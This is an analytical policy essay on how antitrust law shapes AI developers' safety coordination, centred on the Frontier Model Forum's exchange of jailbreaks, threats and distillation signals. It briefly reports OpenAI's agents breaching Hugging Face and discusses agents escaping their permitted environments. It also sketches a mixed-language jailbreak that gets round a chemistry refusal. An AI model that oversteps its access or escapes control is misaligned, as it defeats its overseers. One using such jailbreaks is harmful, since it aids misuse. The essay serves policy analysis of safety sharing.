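On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together so that safety work could keep pace. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Altman added that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption before starting work on public confidence in safety.

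Six days later, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that this makes a subscription worth less. The plaintiffs accept that each company is free to slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption.

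The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies heavily on what the companies said in public. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint cites Amodei's request for a waiver, Altman's reply, and a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged the pressure not to slow down alone.

Public statements can form an illegal agreement, and the government argued in the airline case that fare postings had done so. But those postings named a route, a price and a date, and each airline could see whether the others had followed. General support for going slower, with no stated limit or deadline, is much weaker evidence. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* in 2007, plaintiffs have had to allege facts that make an actual agreement plausible to get past the first stage, because rivals often behave alike without one. The subscribers will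 also have to show that they lost something. Their case, which is still at an early stage, would be stronger if evidence emerged that the companies had privately agreed on the terms of a slowdown.

### Who trusts the companies

Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A month earlier, he had called competition among model developers healthy and pointed to their almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If he is right, customers stand to lose a good deal from a joint slowdown. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant the exemption.

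Other critics fear that the leading developers would use safety to keep smaller rivals out. By October the Trump administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a "ruse". A firm with the best model loses little if everyone pauses, while a challenger may lose its chance to catch up. Shared safety standards can have the same effect if only a large company can afford to meet them. The bill would protect small developers too, as Just Security replies, but it would not require the leaders to let them into an exchange. Outsiders will therefore watch closely who may join the standards body that three of the leading developers plan.

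Several lawyers think existing law gives the companies enough room. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have several routes, with different degrees of protection. Most of the experts quoted in November in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case as a reason not to let enforcers trade competition for other benefits. The agencies have not settled on a view. In September a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more before judging such collaborations, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

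### Sharing findings without agreeing to slow down

Much of this dispute concerns coordinated delay, which an exchange of safety data does not need. The likely treatment of five things that AI developers might do shows how different they are:

| What the developers do | Under existing US law | Under the Schiff–Banks bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tell one another how an attacker defeated a safeguard | Probably lawful if nothing commercial comes with it | Protected if it concerns a covered risk and meets the tests |
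| Tell one another when their next models will launch | Risky, and possible evidence of collusion | Protected only if they prove an exclusive security purpose |
| Decide separately to delay a model | Lawful | No change |
| Agree that all of them will delay | A court might condemn it outright as a limit on output | Protected after notice, if they prove their purpose |
| Jointly ask Congress to require a delay | Lawful, because courts protect such requests | No change |

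For the first row, the lawyers who want guidance instead of an exemption have the better argument. ASIAS operates without an exemption, and the Frontier Model Forum's members already share some findings. A statement from the agencies like their 2014 one on cyber threats would remove much of the remaining doubt. If the risk of private lawsuits still deterred companies from sharing, Congress could pass the bill's sharing clause by itself.

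For the fourth row, guidance would not be enough. The engineers' case suggests that a court would refuse to accept safety as a justification for a joint slowdown, and the agencies cannot change that. Congress would have to authorise any worthwhile slowdown, and it has already done something similar for airlines. Under a 2003 law, the FAA can call a meeting to reduce flights at a badly congested airport. The agency chairs the meeting and sets the target in advance. Every scheduled airline may attend, each makes its offer to the FAA rather than to its competitors, and the public gets a transcript within three business days. The FAA used this procedure in 2004 to reduce delays at Chicago's O'Hare. By contrast, the Schiff–Banks bill would let AI developers set the target themselves, choose who takes part and keep the terms secret.

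## The exchange that frontier AI developers have built

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) runs its exchange without any exemption from competition law, so its members' lawyers had a large part in designing it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023, partly so that companies and governments could securely share information about AI risks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to its *Publications* list. The members' experts and lawyers spent about a year deciding what the companies could tell one another and what legal protection they needed. The Forum announced the resulting agreement on 28 March 2025.

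The Forum had already tried the idea on a small scale. It arranged briefings for researchers at other firms on several jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that Anthropic had published, and on OpenAI's threat reports. The two contributors gave up little, because the briefings drew on material they were making public anyway.

### What the six companies agreed

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three kinds of information that members may exchange. They expose the contributor to different degrees:

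| Kind of information | Examples | What it could tell a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, tampering with training data | Where the contributor's safeguards are weak |
| Threats | Suspected attackers, their methods, technical traces of an attack | Who is targeting the contributor, and perhaps who its customers are |
| Capabilities of concern | Signs that a model could help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or act on its own | How advanced the contributor's model is |

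The exchange covers only serious risks to national security and public safety. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a short list of risks brings together the teams that are building fixes, and that a broader exchange would send them a large amount of material they cannot use.

The agreement also limits recipients to nine uses of the information, including improving safeguards, testing models, detecting attacks, planning for incidents and doing safety research. Suppose one developer finds that a model refuses a dangerous chemistry question in English but answers it when the user mixes two languages. The developer sends the method to the other five. They may try it on their own models, add it to their safety tests and train their models to refuse, but they may not use the same examples to make their models better at chemistry.

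That line is difficult to enforce, because hard chemistry questions with graded answers could serve either purpose, and a rival would struggle to tell from the finished model how its maker had used them. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it has described them only in outline. Its list of publications does not include the agreement, and it mentions no penalty for misuse in its public descriptions.

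Members can also free ride, because the limit on membership does not stop them from receiving information without contributing any. The Forum calls the agreement voluntary and has not said whether all six companies have shared anything.

### What the members have shared

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 gives the fullest account of the exchange's first year. It states that members shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, such as security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the exchange to write guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which are requests whose purpose could be legitimate or harmful, and to build datasets for testing how models respond to them.

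A repository of jailbreaks is probably the most useful of these. It lets a developer test each new version of its model against many known attacks, rather than just the one described in a single warning, and see whether an old weakness has returned.

None of the examples is clearly a capability of concern. Members may have shared information about such capabilities, since the Forum's general statement covers all three categories. But a firm has the most to lose from telling rivals what its unreleased model can do, so the companies may well have shared less about this than about anything else.

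In February the Forum said that the shared information had "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer. By May it was saying that the information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". The second claim is stronger, but the Forum did not name any of the improvements. It also has not published the number of warnings, the share of members that found their own models vulnerable, or how long they took to fix flaws. It has not mentioned an outside check of any of this.

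Secrecy about the attacks themselves is reasonable, because criminals can use a working jailbreak until every developer has blocked it. Counts are much less sensitive. The counts of reports and bulletins from the first quarter of NASA's aviation reporting system identified nobody. The Forum would need to be careful, because a statement that all six members had failed a test would identify every one of them. It could delay publication until they had fixed the flaw, or publish yearly totals.

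In May the Forum promised more updates on the exchange in the coming months. By the end of July it had published briefs on the security of AI agents, on testing models in several languages and on AI tools for biology, but nothing more about what members had shared.

### Distillation as a test case

Distillation, or copying a model by training on its outputs, is harder for the exchange to handle than jailbreaks are. A researcher who finds a jailbreak can see at once that it works, but someone distilling models can spread requests over thousands of accounts at several companies, so that no single developer sees much that looks unusual.

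Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* brief accepts this as legitimate. Copying by others is a safety problem because the copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases the model openly, anyone can download it and use it without the original developer's monitoring.

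The companies also have a commercial reason to care about distillation. In spoken testimony to Congress, reported by Just Security, Meserole, the Forum's director, said that distillation had helped cut American models' lead over foreign ones from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the gap in cyber abilities between closed and openly released models also narrowed, from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Neither figure shows how much of the change came from copying, because the developers catching up were also improving their own methods.

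#### Why pooling would help

Suppose a copier uses the same network addresses to open accounts with three developers, averaging two new accounts per address at each developer. Each developer investigates any address with at least five new accounts. If the accounts are spread at random across the addresses, a developer working alone would investigate about 5% of them. If the three developers combined their counts and kept the same rule, they would investigate 71%.

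Pooling also produces more false alarms. If an innocent address averages 0.2 new accounts at each developer, the rule would flag about 2 innocent addresses in a million using one developer's data and nearly 400 in a million using the pooled data from all three. That rate is acceptable if a flag only leads to a closer look, but the flags are a poor basis for closing accounts automatically.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has suggested that developers share account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and "hashed" prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Two developers that receive the same prompt get the same code, so they can detect the match without showing each other what the customer wrote. But even a small change to the text produces a different code, so a copier could avoid a match by rewording each prompt.

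#### Two accounts of what members are doing

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. On 4 June, Meserole told a House subcommittee that members had "had to take a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. Because of antitrust concerns, they had not discussed how to counter it at all.

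The two accounts are compatible. Bloomberg's headline refers to combating copying, but the article describes efforts to detect it. Meserole acknowledged cautious talks about detection and ruled out only talks about countermeasures. Legis1, which covered the same hearing, also understood the antitrust problem to be about countering distillation. Most likely, then, at least three members were exchanging some signs of distillation, while each decided on its own how to respond.

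How much they exchanged is less clear. Meserole spoke of having a conversation about identifying distillation, which could mean much less than a regular exchange of suspicious accounts. Bloomberg named three of the six members, and the other three may not have taken part. Just Security stated that American companies are not collaborating to stop distillation. That is too strong if it includes detection, but it seems right about joint countermeasures.

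The agreement probably covers the detection of copying. Its definition of threats includes unauthorised access to models, possible attackers and technical indicators of an attack, which fits someone using fraudulent accounts to copy a model. But a list of suspicious accounts may include an honest business with unusual habits, and sharing the list would reveal that customer to the contributor's rivals.

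Countermeasures carry more legal risk. If one developer tells another that an address looks suspicious, each can investigate and decide separately whether to block it. If they agree to refuse the customer, the arrangement starts to look like a boycott. Developers could also give a new model only to trusted partners at first. As Just Security points out, that may achieve little unless every developer with a comparable model does the same, since a copier needs access to only one of them. But an agreement to restrict release would raise the same legal problems as a joint slowdown.

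Meserole's written statement, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), is milder than his spoken remarks. In it he endorses no particular policy, in keeping with the Forum's rule against lobbying, but asks for clear guidance on what companies may share, above all about distillation. He also mentions export controls, which are seldom a problem for American drug companies and airlines sharing safety data. These rules restrict which technology can go abroad, so a developer may need legal advice before sending a technical finding even to a friendly company's overseas office.

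OpenAI has since sounded more confident about antitrust law. *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for an antitrust waiver before the three companies coordinated on safety, and cited the airlines as a precedent. Lehane was discussing safety in general, so this does not show that OpenAI's lawyers would approve a joint plan against copiers. The airlines are also a better precedent for sharing warnings than for agreeing on which customers to serve.

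Detection alone has limits. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. If he is right, whatever detection the developers had did not prevent it.

### How the exchange compares with PSTC and ASIAS

PSTC, the drug companies' consortium, and ASIAS, the airlines' data pool, do more of the six tasks set out at the start, though they have had many more years to develop:

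| | PSTC | ASIAS | FMF exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members share | Safety tests, with data from animal and human studies | Flight recordings and employees' reports | Weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities that a member has already identified |
| Who holds it | Member companies and C-Path | MITRE | The Forum runs a private channel but has not described a central store |
| Who analyses it | Members' scientists, then regulators | MITRE, under the participants' oversight | Apparently each member separately |
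| Protection for reporters | Companies can use known toxicants and leave compounds unnamed | Limited immunity for employees, de-identified records and a federal confidentiality law | Confidentiality and limits on use for firms; nothing described for employees |
| Common format | Agreed terms and grades for tissue damage | Common definitions applied to every airline's recordings | None published |
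| Regulator's role | Advises, then decides whether to accept a test | Helps to fund and run it, but may not use the data to punish | None in the exchange itself |
| Membership | Eight drug companies at the start | More than 220 aircraft operators | Six AI companies |
| Published results | Named biomarkers and detailed reviews | Some warnings and safety measures; benchmarks for participants only | General statements |

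#### Passing on warnings or pooling records

Judging by the Forum's public descriptions, its members mostly share findings. A developer notices a problem, decides it matters and tells the others. In ASIAS, by contrast, airlines submit records of ordinary flights, and analysts search them for problems that no airline has noticed. PSTC's members pooled test results so they could judge a biomarker on more evidence than any one company had.

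A warning is enough when a single case shows what went wrong. In 1974, a United crew descended too early and understood its mistake after landing. Its report could have helped TWA's pilots, but United had no channel for sharing it with them. The Forum has given AI developers such a channel.

The exchange helps much less with a problem that looks like bad luck the first time. Suppose each of six developers encounters a fault once every two years on average, and nobody treats it as a pattern until it has happened three times. The chance that at least one developer sees three cases in a given year, and so knows to warn the rest, is about 8%. If all six pooled their records, an analyst would have a 58% chance of finding three cases in that year.

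Members could close much of that gap by reporting every odd event, provided that somebody counted the reports. Meserole instead recommends that exchanges concentrate on "signal rather than volume" so that important warnings do not get lost. That is sensible advice for a channel read by busy engineers, but it would work poorly for ASIAS, because an analyst cannot know which of a million landings matters without comparing it to the others.

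The Forum is most likely to start by pooling data on distillation, because developers can learn little from a suspicious address until they compare counts. Its test datasets also bring it slightly closer to PSTC, since members now have some tests in common. PSTC went further and gave its data to regulators, whose reviewers found flaws in the study design. Only the Forum's members are in a position to find any flaws in its datasets.

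#### Who can speak, and who is listening

ASAP, the reporting programme for airline employees, protects a pilot who admits an error even if the pilot's manager would rather not hear about it. The Forum describes no similar protection for an engineer at an AI company. Each company decides what to send, so problems that its managers have overlooked or would prefer to keep quiet are unlikely to reach the exchange.

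In its May brief, the Forum warned that companies will hold back if sharing exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive position, and said that taking part should not trigger a legal duty to report. Meserole also wants the government to clarify when the public could obtain information that a developer volunteers. Airlines already have a law on this. Without a similar one, AI developers have a reason to tell officials as little as possible.

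Keeping regulators out of the exchange probably makes members more candid with one another. But it also removes the incentive that Merck and Novartis had, because an AI developer that shares a jailbreak has no prospect of winning a regulator's approval by doing so. And if the members discover a hazard that needs a rule, as airliners needed terrain warning systems, they have to persuade a government that has not seen their evidence. Many developers have separate voluntary arrangements with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but an official who hears from them one at a time may not learn what their combined evidence shows.

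Membership is the most obvious gap. Just Security notes that neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up or smaller company belongs to the Forum. The same jailbreak can work on several companies' models, and a small developer with few security staff would benefit most from a warning, much as the small aircraft operators do. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. It has a better reason to move slowly than ASIAS would, because each new recipient of a dangerous method could leak it.

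### A planned standards authority

Three of the Forum's members are now planning a second body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. The companies were discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

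The authority would set standards for several kinds of work, according to 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of a later report by The Information. They include:

- outside testing of models before release
- developers' reports of safety and security incidents
- the steps by which companies keep safety promises they have already made
- the qualifications of independent auditors.

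The planners have not decided whether the authority would also test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some planners doubt that it has the resources to keep up. People under consideration for senior posts include the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and, as scientific advisers, Beth Barnes of the testing organisation METR and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

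#### FINRA without the government

The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA has power because the law requires most brokers to join, and it can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and reviews its rules.

The AI companies wanted federal oversight as well. Stan reports that the plan stalled when a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration. According to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised President Trump against such a body. 李 reports that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became further involved.

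The current plan borrows FINRA's structure but lacks the legal backing that makes it work. Nobody has set out what enforcement powers the authority would have. If a developer failed a test and released its model anyway, the authority might be able to do little more than report the failure. That could still hurt the developer if large customers or insurers insisted on a certificate, but they don't have to.

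The lack of a supervisor also strengthens the complaint that the leading developers would write rules to suit themselves. When FINRA proposes a rule that would burden small brokers, they can take their objections to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but a small AI developer would have no equivalent agency to appeal to.

#### Who is outside it

The planners do not expect Meta and many developers of open models to be in the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The authority would set that threshold. Its membership rules are undecided.

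Leaving out open models at first is awkward on safety grounds, because users can cheaply train away an openly released model's refusals and the developer cannot take the model back. But standards written by three companies that keep their best models closed may assume that developers can monitor how people use their models, which open developers usually cannot do. Critics of the plan fear that such standards would shut out competitors, and their case would be stronger if open developers had no say in the drafting.

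Others object to self-regulation altogether. Bill Gates said in September that it was not enough for AI. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes set one up to answer public worry. The Forum's record gives this doubt some support, since three years after its launch outsiders still cannot name a flaw that its exchange fixed.

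The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of the year or early in 2027. If it launches, its incident standards could give developers the common format that the Forum's exchange lacks, and its auditors could check claims that members now make about themselves. It could also do for AI what MITRE does for airlines, if developers sent it their incident reports and its staff analyzed the combined set. The reported plans cover how developers should write those reports but do not mention anyone looking for patterns in them.

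## How frontier AI differs from the two industries

Analysts who searched AI developers' incident reports for patterns would be doing the same job as MITRE, but with very different records. Eight differences between frontier AI and the two older industries could weaken the comparison, some more than others. Self-driving car companies help us judge which matter most, because they face only some of the eight.

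### Hazard tests also measure ability

A raised KIM-1 reading shows that a rat's kidney is injured but reveals almost nothing about whether the drug works. A test of whether an AI model can help someone make a dangerous virus also measures the model's knowledge of biology, which drug companies would pay for. If a developer warns its rivals that its unreleased model completed eight of the ten steps in such a test, up from three for its previous model, the rivals learn about a hazard and also roughly how fast the developer is improving.

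Remedies have the same problem. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that alignment techniques, which train a model to behave as its developer intends, are both a safeguard and a capability. The paper proposes sorting information by who may see it. Governments would see everything, including details of training runs and planned uses, while other developers and outside experts would see only information about risks, harms and safeguards. Rivals would still see evidence of dangerous capabilities, so the proposal does not solve the hardest case. Kolt and colleagues concede that the categories overlap a good deal.

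These secrets don't last long, though. Once a developer releases a model, anyone with access can test it, and the leading developers already publish many of their own results. A dangerous-capability score is therefore most sensitive before release, much as data on a compound are most sensitive before a drug company abandons it. A developer can also share the test and the safeguard while keeping the score to itself. But waiting until release to share a score helps little if the hazard comes from a model the company uses only internally.

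### Six companies, each with its own model

Dozens of US airlines fly the same few Boeing and Airbus aircraft types, so a fault that one airline finds probably matters to others, and an anonymized record could have come from any of them. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, which mostly train their own models. A description of how one model failed may identify its developer to engineers in the field, even without ruling out the other members, and the finding may be of no use to the other five.

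The evidence is mixed on whether an attack that works on one company's model will work on another's. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used a computer search to find strings of text that defeated the safeguards of small, openly available models, then tried the same strings on commercial models. The attacks worked about two-thirds of the time on Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. Those models are now obsolete, but the result suggests that a rival's warning is worth testing even if it often doesn't apply.

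The older industries also started sharing data with few members. PSTC began with eight companies and ASIAS, by its own count, with seven airlines. Drug molecules differ from one another at least as much as language models do, yet a common test still worked across them. Having few members probably makes trust easier to build, but it also means that AI developers can't rely on anonymity as airlines do. They therefore need firm rules on what a recipient may do with a record whose source it can guess.

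### No licence to earn

An airline needs an FAA certificate to carry passengers, and a drug company needs approval to sell a medicine. Merck and Novartis shared their kidney data because they wanted a decision from a regulator. Neither American nor EU law requires a developer to obtain a general licence before releasing a frontier model, so sharing evidence can't help a developer get one.

Lawmakers have instead concentrated on making developers report incidents. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act's reporting duty still applies to the company.

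In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is among its original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors drew it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported. The table compares the two laws with the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026):

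| | California | European Union | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office | The US Commerce Department |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours |
| Deadline when lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to law enforcement |
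| Theft of a model's weights that injures nobody | Not reportable | Reportable as a serious security breach | Reportable |
| What other developers learn | Anonymised yearly totals, from 2027 | Nothing routinely | Anonymised yearly totals, from 2028 |

The FRONTIER Act would also cover loss of control of a model even if nobody was hurt, whereas California's law requires a death or injury. The bill would therefore be more likely to cover an event like the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But it does not define loss of control, and after the breach Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. The bill would probably also stop California from enforcing its own reporting rules against developers.

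The last row of the table matters most for an exchange. Officials would learn what happened, but an engineer at a rival company would get only a yearly total and couldn't tell from it what to fix. None of the three schemes requires anyone to warn the other developers.

The FRONTIER Act also does little to encourage candour, and a cautious lawyer would advise a developer to report on time but write as little as possible. A developer that failed to report could owe up to $1 million for each day of delay, but one that reported early and frankly would get no leniency for the underlying mistake. State attorneys general could ask to receive the incident reports. The bill exempts outside assessors' reports from the Freedom of Information Act and protects licensed assessors from most lawsuits. It gives neither protection to developers that file incident reports, although general rules on confidential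 business information might keep some of those reports private.

A regulator could encourage AI companies to share safety data even without the power to license them. The FAA offers leniency to airlines and employees who report their own errors, rather than faster approvals to airlines that join ASIAS, and any agency with the power to punish could offer similar leniency. California has made a start by protecting some safety staff at AI companies from retaliation if they report catastrophic risks.

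The FRONTIER Act might also create a reward like the one PSTC's members wanted. The largest developers would have to hire licensed assessors, and the Commerce Department would license assessors only after approving their benchmarks and methods. If several approved assessors used a shared test, it would have official standing, and developers would have a reason to help improve it. The department could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, much as the FAA can ground an aircraft.

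All this depends on Congress. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### Models change faster than tests can qualify

The FDA took 23 months to review PSTC's full submission for its liver marker. AI developers collectively release models almost weekly, as the FTC's chairman has pointed out, so a regulator working at the FDA's speed would finish reviewing a model after its developer had replaced it.

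The objection is partly mistaken, because a test can remain useful after the products it was first used on have been replaced. KIM-1 can detect kidney damage from drugs invented after the regulators accepted it in 2008. A good test of whether an AI agent stays inside its permitted environment could likewise outlast many models, if its operators kept writing new questions. Warnings can also be issued much faster than official decisions. NASA's reporting system issued 130 bulletins in its first quarter.

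Rapid replacement makes pooling more important in one respect, because each developer has less time to notice a fault by itself. Suppose that six developers' models share a fault, that each developer encounters it once a year on average, and that analysts need three sightings to recognise a pattern. The table shows their chance of getting those three sightings before the developers replace their models:

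| Models replaced after | One developer alone | Six developers pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 32% | over 99.9% |
| 12 months | 8% | 94% |
| 3 months | 0.2% | 19% |

When models last only three months, a developer working alone has almost no chance of identifying a fault, and even developers that pool their reports usually fail. But if new models inherit the fault, analysts can keep adding new sightings to the old ones. Many faults will probably recur when developers build each model with much the same methods as the last, so an exchange should keep its records after the models are retired.

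### Nobody agrees on what to count

Harm from frontier AI is harder to establish than harm from aircraft or drugs. A plane crash is obvious, and a pathologist can examine a kidney for damage from a drug. But people dispute whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide, or whether a hacker would have succeeded without a model's help. The worst harms that developers worry about have not happened, so nobody can count them.

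Existing incident databases do not fill the gap. In 2024 Kolt and colleagues put the AI Incident Database at more than 2,000 reports, but noted that it covers only tangible harms from AI systems already in use. It leaves out near misses and weaknesses that have not yet caused harm. It also has no measure of use comparable to the number of flights, which analysts can use to calculate an airline accident rate. A count of AI incidents may therefore rise because AI became more dangerous, because more people used it or because journalists took more interest.

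Aviation's counts are less settled than they look, and tallies of close encounters near Reagan National Airport have conflicted. Airlines shared flight data for years without settling such questions, because they mostly looked for warning signs such as unstable approaches. AI developers could similarly count, for example, how many times per thousand test runs an agent tries to leave its permitted environment.

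Airlines know that unstable landing approaches matter because investigators have traced crashes back to them. Nobody has traced a catastrophe to an escaped AI agent, so AI developers could agree on the number of escapes and still disagree about what that number measures. They have a better basis for agreement on fraud and cyberattacks, which have real victims and can be traced to their causes.

### Attackers can use the warnings

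AI developers can't warn the public as freely as the FAA can. If they publish a working method for defeating a model's safeguards, criminals can use it, whereas an airline bulletin about ice in a fuel system doesn't make the ice more dangerous.

Secrets also become harder to keep as an exchange adds members. If each member has a 2% chance of leaking a dangerous method in a given year, and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is 11% with six members, 55% with forty and nearly 99% with 220. ASIAS has about 220 operators. The real leak rate is unknown, but an AI exchange cannot simply copy ASIAS's open approach to membership.

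Computer security offers a better precedent for frontier AI than aviation does. Banks have exchanged warnings about hackers through a shared centre since 1999. Google's security researchers normally give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. AI developers can use both methods, telling a few trusted companies first and others once a fix exists. But fixes to AI models are less reliable. A software company can often fix a particular flaw completely, while a model trained to refuse one version of a request may still answer another. Openly released models are even harder to fix because their developers cannot recall them.

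### The prize for being first

No airline expects to carry all the world's passengers, but some people at the leading AI companies expect that the first company to build a system better than people at most work could use it to speed up its own research and turn a short lead into a long one. A company that believes this will be very reluctant to share even small pieces of information that might help a rival.

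Drug companies also compete for large rewards, but they shared their kidney tests, partly because patents protect their products. A rival that learns the structure of a patented drug can't sell it until the patent expires, normally twenty years after filing. AI developers protect many of their training methods by secrecy alone, so they cannot recover their advantage once rivals learn a method.

When firms decide whether to share safety data, how much they stand to gain from beating their rivals matters less than whether the data would help those rivals compete. Knowing that KIM-1 detects kidney injury did not help Novartis copy Merck's drugs. An AI developer can similarly share a jailbreak, because it reveals a weakness in the developer's model but not how to build the model. The developer has a much stronger reason to withhold a training technique that makes a model safer and more capable.

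### Rivals in China

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum are American, and Chinese developers are among their main competitors. An exchange that helps members detect Chinese copying cannot easily include Chinese companies, even though those companies' models could cause the same accidents.

In aviation, rival countries can share safety information even when relations are poor. After a China Eastern airliner crashed in 2022, killing all 132 people aboard, Chinese investigators sent its recorders to Washington, where the NTSB helped read them. International rules gave the Americans a role because Boeing had designed the aircraft. But such cooperation has limits, and three years after the crash China had still not published a final report.

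AI has no similar rules, and a model's designer and operator are often in the same country, so one government has no automatic right to join another's investigation. Under Singapore's proposed pilot, governments rather than companies would exchange reports. That seems more plausible, at least for hazards such as agents that escape their developers' control, where neither government gains from the other's accident. It would not help with distillation, because each government would suspect the other of using what it learned.

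### Self-driving cars as a test

Self-driving companies have some of the airlines' advantages for sharing safety data. Crashes are visible, and the police record many of them. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes, and California issues permits for testing driverless cars. Attackers would also gain relatively little from learning that a car struggles in tunnels. But a self-driving company's safety records reveal how its product works, and the company expects a large reward for reaching the market first. If visible accidents and a regulator were enough to make rival firms share safety data, self-driving companies would share their crash data.

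Carmakers and self-driving companies mostly do not share crash data. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) investigates why. It draws on interviews conducted in 2023 with twelve people from twelve organisations, each lasting 50 to 90 minutes, about how they handled records of crashes and near-crashes. Half worked in the conventional car industry and half in specialised self-driving technology. The paper describes all twelve as company employees, but its list of interviewees marks three as having academic affiliations, including a professor.

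None of the twelve reported using outside crash data to design vehicles, though they did not doubt that sharing would help. One complained that different companies' cars repeatedly collected the same data around San Francisco Bay. They also thought they could overcome the usual technical objections, since most already blurred faces to protect privacy and their companies had ways to reduce the volume of data. Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that privacy may serve partly as an excuse for not sharing.

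The interviewees worried most that sharing crash data would expose their companies' engineering. A rival could learn how a company defines a dangerous event, how its sensors and software work and where its cars fail. For example, one engineer's team had realised that a motorcyclist hit by a car will probably end up lying on the road, so it treated a person on the ground as a sign of a serious collision. A competitor who saw the team's labelled records could copy that idea. The records might also show who was legally responsible for a crash.

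Finding and labelling such events is expensive. One interviewee described a team of 600 to 700 people doing this work. Another called data "the new gold", and companies that had paid for the work regarded the results as theirs.

Some of this secrecy probably protects very little. Most interviewees' companies thought they had a unique advantage, yet the interviewees described cars collecting near-identical data on the same streets. Each company knows the value of its own records but has to guess at the value of its rivals', so it is likely to overestimate how unusual its own are. Drug companies guarded their old animal studies for decades before eTOX, then found they could pool thousands of them.

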